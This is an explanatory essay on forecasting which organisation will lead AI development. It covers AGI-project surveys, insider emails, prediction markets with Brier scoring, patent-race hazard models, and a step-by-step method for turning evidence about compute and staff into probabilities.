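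The absence of evidence is therefore strong evidence against some kinds of project and almost no evidence against others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that some state has a secret programme on the scale of a leading lab, and an 80% chance that outsiders would have seen signs of such a programme by now. If there are no signs, the chance that it exists falls to about 1%. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 50% chance that some state has a small secret group with an important unpublished method, but only a 10% chance that outsiders would have noticed such a group. The absence of signs then lowers the chance only to about 47%.

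The starting figures are guesses, and a forecaster with access to intelligence reports would choose different ones. But a hidden rival to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026 would be likely only if the chance of detecting it were implausibly low. A government is more likely to get there first by taking over a company that is already ahead, or by inventing a method that needs few chips and keeping it secret.

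## How good were earlier judgements of who would lead?

People tried to predict who would lead AI long before 2026, using much the same evidence as today: size, money, publications and plans. Some of their judgements are now old enough to check, including those in two surveys of research projects, emails made public in lawsuits, a bestselling book and several years of betting. Only the bets came with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding who was right, so the others take some interpreting.

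### Two surveys of projects aiming at general AI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, drew up the most systematic early lists of projects that were trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72. Both surveys recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, attention to safety and any military links, and whether its code was open.

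The researchers relied on public information from a specialist journal, conference proceedings and web searches, and in 2020 they added a database of start-ups and a site where programmers share code. The wider search showed that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Baum's first survey had found fewer than two-thirds of them, though nearly all the ones it missed were small.

A project counted as active if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years. Uber AI Labs was therefore on the 2020 list, although Uber had announced that May that it was closing the lab. Size depended mainly on the number of full-time staff, and a project with about 50 or more counted as large.

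| Project | Size in the 2020 survey | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Large | Merged with Google Brain in 2023; still a leading lab |
| OpenAI | Large | Released ChatGPT in 2022; still a leading lab |
| Human Brain Project | Large | Ended in 2023 |
| Blue Brain | Large | Ended in 2024 |
| Microsoft Research AI | Medium-large | Microsoft built its AI products mainly on OpenAI's models |
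| Vicarious | Medium-large | Alphabet bought it in 2022 for its robotics work |
| CommAI (Facebook) | Medium | Other teams at the company built Llama |
| Cyc | Medium | Kept to hand-written knowledge; no leading model |
| Baidu Research | Small-medium | Baidu released its Ernie chatbot in 2023 |

Two of the four largest projects became leading labs. The other two tried to simulate brains, and they left neuroscientists with useful tools and data but did not produce general AI. (The last three rows are well-known projects, not a random sample. Most of the obscure ones probably did worse.)

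Size was still a good filter. Four names drawn at random from the 72 would include both DeepMind and OpenAI only about once in 426 tries. But both labs were already famous, so a reader hardly needed a survey to find them. They were also in the same size class, although DeepMind had several times as many staff.

Fitzgerald and colleagues described projects without predicting a winner, so it would be unfair to judge them right or wrong. They used a project's size only as a rough proxy for its capacity to build AGI, and warned that it could mislead. A fairer test is whether someone who relied on their list in 2020 would have been watching the right organisations.

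The record is mixed. Of the five American developers with the most compute in 2026, only OpenAI, Google and Facebook (now Meta) had a project on the list of 72. Four of the main Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, had none. Four of these nine companies did not exist yet. Anthropic's founders were still at OpenAI when the researchers collected most of their data, between June and September 2020, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all date from 2023. Z.ai had existed since 2019, but the researchers did not list it, perhaps because they searched mainly in English. They did check Alibaba and found no AGI project there.

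The survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to study one by one. Google's DeepMind qualified, but Google Brain, the company's other large AI group, was left out as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer three years before the survey. Baidu Research was included after claiming in 2018 to be working on AGI. A group's methods would have been a better guide to future breakthroughs than its stated goal.

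### What insiders expected

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left its board in February 2018, made a much bolder judgement that December. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he told its leaders that the chance of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources is 0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

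Whether Musk was wrong depends on what counts as the dramatic change he said OpenAI needed to become relevant. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and secured $1 billion from Microsoft that July. If that was a dramatic change, his forecast never applied. But Musk had called for billions every year, and OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020 with far less. By his own standard OpenAI had not changed enough, yet it became relevant anyway. He was right that costs would rise, and they soon reached billions of dollars a year.

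Musk also had a stake in the answer, because early in 2018 he had wanted OpenAI to merge with Tesla, his car company. An earlier statement from OpenAI (2024) includes an email in which he called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he thought even that chance was small.

OpenAI's own chief executive was not much more confident, even after GPT-3. In October 2020, months after the model's release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, according to Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes documents from court cases.

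Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made one of the better judgements. In a 2019 email he singled out OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain for "the scale of their ambition", according to Fortune (2024). Scott had unusually direct evidence, because Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce Google's BERT model. Two of the three leading labs of 2026 descend from the groups he named, and the third, Anthropic, came out of OpenAI.

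Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor who had run Google's Chinese business, named seven giants of AI in *AI Superpowers* (2018): Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. He argued that AI had entered an age of implementation, in which data and competent engineers would matter more than rare discoveries. If a company did make another advance as big as deep learning, he thought it would most likely be Google.

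Google had published the transformer the year before the book came out, so Lee picked the right company but underestimated how soon methods would change. His list of seven giants has held up well as a guide to which companies could fund AI, and three of them have stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. It was less accurate about who would build the best models, leaving out two of the top three.

### Google written off, DeepSeek overlooked

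After ChatGPT appeared, opinion turned sharply against Google. In December 2022 Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, wrote that Google might be only a year or two from total disruption, because AI would replace the page of search results. Google's search advertising revenue then grew by more than a fifth in two years, to $198 billion in 2024. Forecasts that Google was finished would have looked wrong, although a forecast that it would be behind in a year's time would have looked good, because its models trailed OpenAI's through most of 2023. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, partly because of Google's progress with Gemini.

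In spring 2023 a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people working on open models. This was half right, because open-weight models have followed the leaders closely but have not overtaken them.

The usual mistake about DeepSeek was to leave it out. In 2024 Chinese investors and journalists talked about six "AI Tigers": Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. DeepSeek got its money from the hedge fund behind it, so people who followed venture capital deals could easily miss it. People who followed model releases had more warning, because DeepSeek's V2 set off a price war in China in May 2024 and its V3 came out that December.

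Mousterou (2025) suggested that Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and 01.AI's Yi team were probably future leaders. The post included prices from 3 January 2025 on Polymarket, a betting site that did not list any of the three separately. DeepSeek released its R1 model 17 days after the date of those prices. The post was less accurate about 01.AI, which gave up training very large models at about the same time.

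### Betting on the best model

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 83 cents implies about an 83% chance. Betting on which company has the best AI model has become popular. The market for January 2026 covered 25 companies and attracted $29 million in trading, according to Accrue, a site that lists such markets.

To decide which company has the best AI model, Polymarket has generally used the Chatbot Arena ranking, which depends on visitors' votes. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, the October 2025 market resolved in favour of the company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on the 31st. Alphabetical order settled ties, so Google would have won a tie with xAI.

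That market used raw scores. A market described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* used scores with "style control", which corrects for voters' preference for long and neatly formatted answers. The market for the end of 2026 goes by rank first and uses scores only to break ties, according to Struct, another site that tracks these bets. So three markets with nearly the same title could have three different winners.

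The most common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²

where *p* is the probability given to "yes" and *o* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Musk's 0% scores 1, the worst possible, if one decides that OpenAI never met his condition. For a question with several options, one adds up the squares for all of them, and the worst possible score is 2.

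According to Mousterou's figures, traders on 3 January 2025 gave Google an 83% chance of leading at the end of the month and OpenAI 13%. Anthropic had 2%, xAI and Meta had about 1% or less each, and all other companies together had 2%. A Gemini model did lead on 31 January, so the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.05. Equal chances for all six options would have scored 0.83.

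But Google was already in first place when traders set those prices, and a forecast of no change would have scored a perfect 0. One result also proves little. A well-judged 83% forecast should be wrong about one time in six, and this one would have scored 1.45 if OpenAI had taken the lead. Markets this close to their deadline mostly reflect the current ranking. Struct shows that around mid-June 2026, when a Claude model was already first, traders gave Anthropic a 92% chance of leading at the end of the month.

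Questions about longer periods are more informative, and people disagree about them more. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from a Taiwanese news outlet, describes a bet on Kalshi, another prediction market, about which company will lead the coding ranking of a test called LiveBench on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, which implies a chance of nearly 60%. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. Anthropic was leading by two points at the time, but seven of the panellists thought a new OpenAI model built for coding was most likely to change the order.

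The market gives Anthropic a 60% chance of winning, and the panel gives it 35%. If Anthropic wins, the market will have a clearly better score than the panel (0.16 against 0.42, where lower is better). If it doesn't, the panel will have the clearly better score (0.12 against 0.36).

All nine Kalshi contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins, which the panel gave a 9.5% chance. This was a real possibility because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was already fifth with a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that scored higher than the original.

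An accurate bet on a chatbot leaderboard can still miss who will make breakthroughs, because the leaderboard is based on visitors' votes on chatbot answers, which are weak evidence of who can do something new. In mid-October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%, 商傳媒 reported. OpenAI had published two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis a week earlier, and it published its 3-SAT and Yang–Mills results before the month was over. The traders may still have been right about the leaderboard.

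Users of the betting site Manifold have bet on who will first build AGI, which is closer to the real question. Nobody can score these bets yet, and people who disagree about what counts as AGI may never agree on who won. Surveys of experts don't help much either. The research group AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but it asked mainly when AI would reach various abilities, not which organisation would get there first.

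### Errors that keep coming back

Forecasters have often given too much weight to size and fame. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated in an email that Google Brain had around 100,000. A ranking by number of chips would have put OpenAI far behind, three years before it released GPT-3. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", above a forwarded message about the top AI institutions that seems to have included a chart of papers at a research conference. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, answered that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

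Musk may have exaggerated on purpose. In 2016 he had told colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This can be good advice for a manager who wants people to hurry, but it biases probability estimates. Size helps separate serious contenders from the rest, as the 2020 survey shows, but it has been much less useful for ranking those contenders.

People also tend to assume that the current method will last, even when they are about to replace it. In his reply to Musk, Brockman described self-play as OpenAI's credible path. That December, Altman sent Musk an update that began with a video game tournament and demonstrations of a robot hand. It then covered progress on language, with the hope that a model might write short stories the following year. Musk sent his 0% email nine days later, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than two months after that.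 The progress on language was the best evidence against Musk's forecast, but neither he nor Altman seems to have seen how important it was.

Lists of contenders always leave out organisations founded later, such as the four developers missing from the 2020 survey. Some markets leave room for newcomers. According to Struct, Polymarket's market for the end of 2025 had a contract on an unnamed "Company B", which the site could later replace with a real name.

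People remember the striking misses, and the bias this creates in the record is the hardest error to correct. OpenAI published Musk's emails to weaken his lawsuit against it, so it had a reason to choose the ones that had turned out wrong. Scott's email is also available because of a court case. Thousands of dull, reasonable forecasts from the same years have disappeared, along with many bad ones that didn't embarrass anyone prominent. A fair test would collect every forecast made by a certain date, before anyone looked at the results, and score them all. Without such a test, we can learn from the famous mistakes how these judgements go wrong, but we can't tell how often they do.

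## How can the evidence be turned into probabilities?

Evidence about chips, staff and plans has to be converted into a probability, whereas a bet on a prediction market already implies one. A forecaster can get a first estimate from a simple model of a race used by economists who study patents, and then adjust that estimate.

### The race model

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms competing for a single invention, with the whole prize going to the first. In the model, a firm that spends more has a higher hazard rate, its chance per unit of time of making the invention if it has not yet done so. Each firm's rate stays constant during the race, and one firm's success does not make another's more or less likely.

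If a lab has a hazard rate of *h* a year, the probability that it has not made the breakthrough after *t* years is e^(−ht). With a rate of 0.4, for example, its chance of succeeding within a year is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

For several independent labs, one multiplies these chances together. If *H* is the sum of all their rates, the chance that nobody has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−Ht). The chance that lab *i* then succeeds in the next instant, *dt*, is hᵢ dt. Adding this up over every instant until a deadline *T* gives the lab's chance of being first:

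∫₀ᵀ hᵢ e^(−Ht) dt = (hᵢ / H) × (1 − e^(−HT))

The second part, 1 − e^(−HT), is the chance that anyone succeeds before the deadline. With no deadline it equals 1, so the lab's chance of being first is hᵢ / H, its share of the total rate. If five labs each have a rate of 0.4 and the deadline is one year away, each has a 17% chance of being first, and there is a 14% chance that nobody succeeds.

### An example using compute

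To use the model, a forecaster needs a hazard rate for each lab. A simple choice is to make it proportional to the lab's compute raised to a power *a*. Doubling the rate takes twice as much compute if *a* is 1, and four times as much if *a* is 0.5. Loury assumed that returns eventually diminish as spending grows, which suggests a value below 1 for labs that are already large.

The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, which are uncertain and already out of date. It shows how the method works but is not a forecast, because it includes only compute.

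| Organisation | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1, with 15% for others | *a* = 0.5, with 15% for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Meta | 16% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Everyone else | – | – | 15% | 15% |

(The columns may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

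Changing *a* from 1 to 0.5 changes each lab's probability by at most about four percentage points. Uncertainty about compute has a larger effect. With *a* = 1 and the other four labs at their median compute estimates, Google DeepMind's chance in the first column would be 18% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for its compute and 36% at the top, enough to move it from third place to first.

### How much to reserve for everyone else

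Giving 15% to everyone else reduces each lab's chance by 15% of its former value, so OpenAI falls from 28% to 24%. With *a* = 1, this is the same as assuming that all other organisations together have a slightly higher hazard rate than Meta.

How much probability to give organisations outside the expected leaders depends on the event. Of the seven major advances since 2012, at least two (AlexNet and DeepSeek-R1) came from organisations that few people would have listed among the leaders beforehand. Two in seven is about 29%, but seven famous cases are a poor sample, and building a leading model has become much more expensive. A share of 30% seems reasonable for inventing a method, and perhaps 10% for being first to scale one up.

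Forecasters sometimes allow for outsiders. In Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, a question about a reasoning contest, 23 forecasters gave OpenAI 29% and "Another organization" 28%. An organisation outside the six named companies won, so anyone who had considered only those six would have given the correct answer no chance.

Crowd forecasts can also serve as a check, though they can be inconsistent. On Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), forecasters gave Alphabet 35%, OpenAI 21% and Anthropic 18%. By June 2026, Anthropic had risen to 26% and the other two were almost unchanged, which left about 19% for everyone else. On a separate Metaculus question in July, forecasters gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation.

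If both forecasts were right, governments, universities and non-profits would have a 13% chance, leaving only 6% for Meta, SpaceXAI, every Chinese company and every start-up. That is hard to believe. Some forecasters may have counted OpenAI as a non-profit because a foundation controls it, or the two groups may have disagreed. Either way, a forecaster who used both numbers would contradict themselves.

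### When being first matters little

In the example of five labs with rates of 0.4, four labs are still in the race after the first succeeds. Their combined rate is 1.6 a year, so the chance that at least one follows within three months is

1 − e^(−1.6 × 0.25) = 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

The chance that another organisation follows within a year is 80%, assuming that the others learn nothing from the winner. If seeing the breakthrough doubled their rates, the chance of one following within three months would rise to 55%.

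Officials preparing for a dangerous new ability may therefore care less about who gets it first than about how many labs will soon have it. In the same example, the chance that at least two labs succeed within a year is 53%, three times the chance that any particular lab comes first. Being first matters more if the winner can use its head start to pull further ahead.

### Shared ideas and near-ties

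Real near-ties can be much closer than the model predicts. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. At a combined rate of 1.6 successes a year, the chance of a second success within four hours is less than one in 1,000. Even if the rates were ten times as high, it would be under 1%.

The proofs shared some ideas but differed in key steps. Aaronson adds that Anthropic's proof established a somewhat higher minimum for the number of calculations needed, so neither company seems to have just copied the other. But both had similar models and could build on the same published mathematics. Competition to publish can also make discoveries look closer together than they were, and people remember near-ties better than results that only one lab found.

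When labs rely on the same idea, it is more likely that all of them fail, and also that several succeed. Suppose five labs are pursuing an idea that has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each lab independently succeeds at a rate of 0.4 a year, and if it isn't, none can succeed. Each lab then has about a 16% chance of success within a year. A forecaster who treated the labs as independent would calculate a 59% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 43%. Once one lab has succeeded, the idea must be sound, so the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds within the next year is 80%, compared with 51% in the independent calculation.

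A year without a breakthrough would also be informative, cutting the chance that the idea is sound from 50% to 12%. In Loury's model, a forecaster learns nothing from waiting, because the hazard rates are known and never change.

Researchers who change jobs also make the labs more alike, and near-ties more likely.

### Experience and reactions to competitors

In the simple model, a lab's past work gives it no advantage. If a newcomer and a lab with ten years' experience make the same effort today, they have the same hazard rate. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, corrects this by using

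h = λu + γz^ψ

where *u* is a firm's current effort and *z* is its accumulated knowledge. The numbers λ and γ set how much each one counts, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge brings increasing or diminishing returns. For example, let λ and γ both be 0.1 and ψ be 1, and let two labs each make an effort of 1. If one has three units of knowledge and the other has one, their rates are 0.4 and 0.2. The more experienced lab would have a two-thirds chance of being first if those rates stayed the same.

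Doraszelski also lets knowledge fade, for instance because staff leave, as many of AlphaFold's creators have left Google DeepMind.

A lead can also change how hard competitors work. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can keep a follower out of the race, provided both firms would lose money by racing to the end. That condition probably doesn't hold in AI, where coming second can still be very profitable. In Doraszelski's model, the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

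Doraszelski gives the example of the race to read the human genome. When the company Celera challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003. Doraszelski says Celera beat the project to a draft in 2000, but the two announced their drafts together that June, and many people call it a tie.

Adding another competitor can change everyone's effort, but economists' models differ on whether it rises or falls. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the start, and each spends less when it has more rivals. In Lee and Wilde's (1980), firms keep paying until one of them wins, and each spends more when it has more rivals, partly because someone will probably win sooner and end the payments. AI labs have both kinds of cost, in long chip contracts and running expenses, so a forecaster cannot assume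 that a new competitor will leave the other labs' rates unchanged.

### Adjusting without counting an advantage twice

Money, staff and compute usually rise together, because money buys the other two. Suppose one lab has twice the revenue of its only competitor and has spent it on twice the compute and twice the staff. Multiplying these three advantages would give the lab eight times its competitor's hazard rate and an 89% chance of being first. But because the revenue paid for the compute and staff, this counts the same advantage three times. A ratio of two is more reasonable, and gives the lab a 67% chance.

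One solution is to start with compute and ask what each further piece of evidence would add if the labs had equal compute. Headcount would add little, because labs with more chips usually have more people. Unusually good retention might add something. A forecaster who thought retention made Anthropic's hazard rate 25% higher would raise its chance from 17% to 20% in the example with *a* = 1 and 15% for others.

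Recent results are especially easy to double-count because they partly reflect talent and compute. If Anthropic gets credit for matching OpenAI's models with less compute, it should not get full credit again for the researchers who made this possible.

An organisation's research plan justifies adjusting its probability only if the plan differs from competitors' plans and there is some reason to expect it to work. The adjustment for risk appetite depends on the event being forecast, because technical boldness matters most for inventing a method and caution about harm matters most for a release.

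### Scorecards and their weights

Many people prefer to score each lab on several criteria and take a weighted average, but the ranking can depend entirely on the weights. The table shows three invented labs, scored out of ten. Lab A has 10 for compute, 5 for talent and 6 for plans, Lab B has 6, 9 and 6, and Lab C has 7, 7 and 8.

| Weights (compute, talent, plans) | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | First |
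|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 7.75 | 6.75 | 7.25 | A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 6.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 | B |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 6.75 | 6.75 | 7.50 | C |

All three sets of weights are defensible, and each puts a different lab first. Someone who already favours one of the labs can easily justify the weights that put it first. Choosing the weights before seeing the scores helps, as does trying several sets. A lab that comes first under all of them has a much stronger claim.

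The scores are not probabilities. A lead of 7.50 to 7.25 could mean a 51% or a 90% chance of winning, depending on how much luck is involved and how well the criteria predict success.

### A procedure

1. Define the event, the deadline and the test that will settle it. Small differences in wording matter. The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the next year that it had developed AGI. A company controls its own announcements, so this was not the chance that OpenAI would build it.

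2. List the candidates, and include "another organisation" and "nobody by the deadline". Decide in advance how to treat ties, mergers and a model that one company trains and another releases.

3. Set a base rate. First estimate the chance that anyone succeeds in time, using how often similar advances have happened, then divide that chance among the candidates. If there is a 50% chance that someone will succeed by the end of 2028, and OpenAI has 24% of the total hazard rate, its chance of being first by then is 12%.

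4. Adjust the hazard rates, and write down a reason for each change and what it adds to the evidence already used. Then divide each rate by the new total, so that raising one lab's chance lowers the others'.

5. Give a range as well as a single number. Varying *a* from 0.5 to 1 and the share for other organisations from 10% to 30% gives OpenAI between 17% and 26% if there is no deadline. The true range is wider because compute is uncertain too. An expert's confidence is no substitute for this. Dafoe notes that AI researchers who answered a major survey were not known to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often things happen. He also recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. The Wrights flew two years later.

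6. Record what would change the forecast, and by roughly how much. The panel in the 商傳媒 report on coding models did part of this. Besides a new OpenAI model, it named a stronger Anthropic model and new open-weight models as events that could change the odds. Some events will not be on anyone's list. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June 2026, and the model did not return until 1 July. A forecaster should therefore also review the numbers on fixed dates, whether or not any of the listed events has happened.
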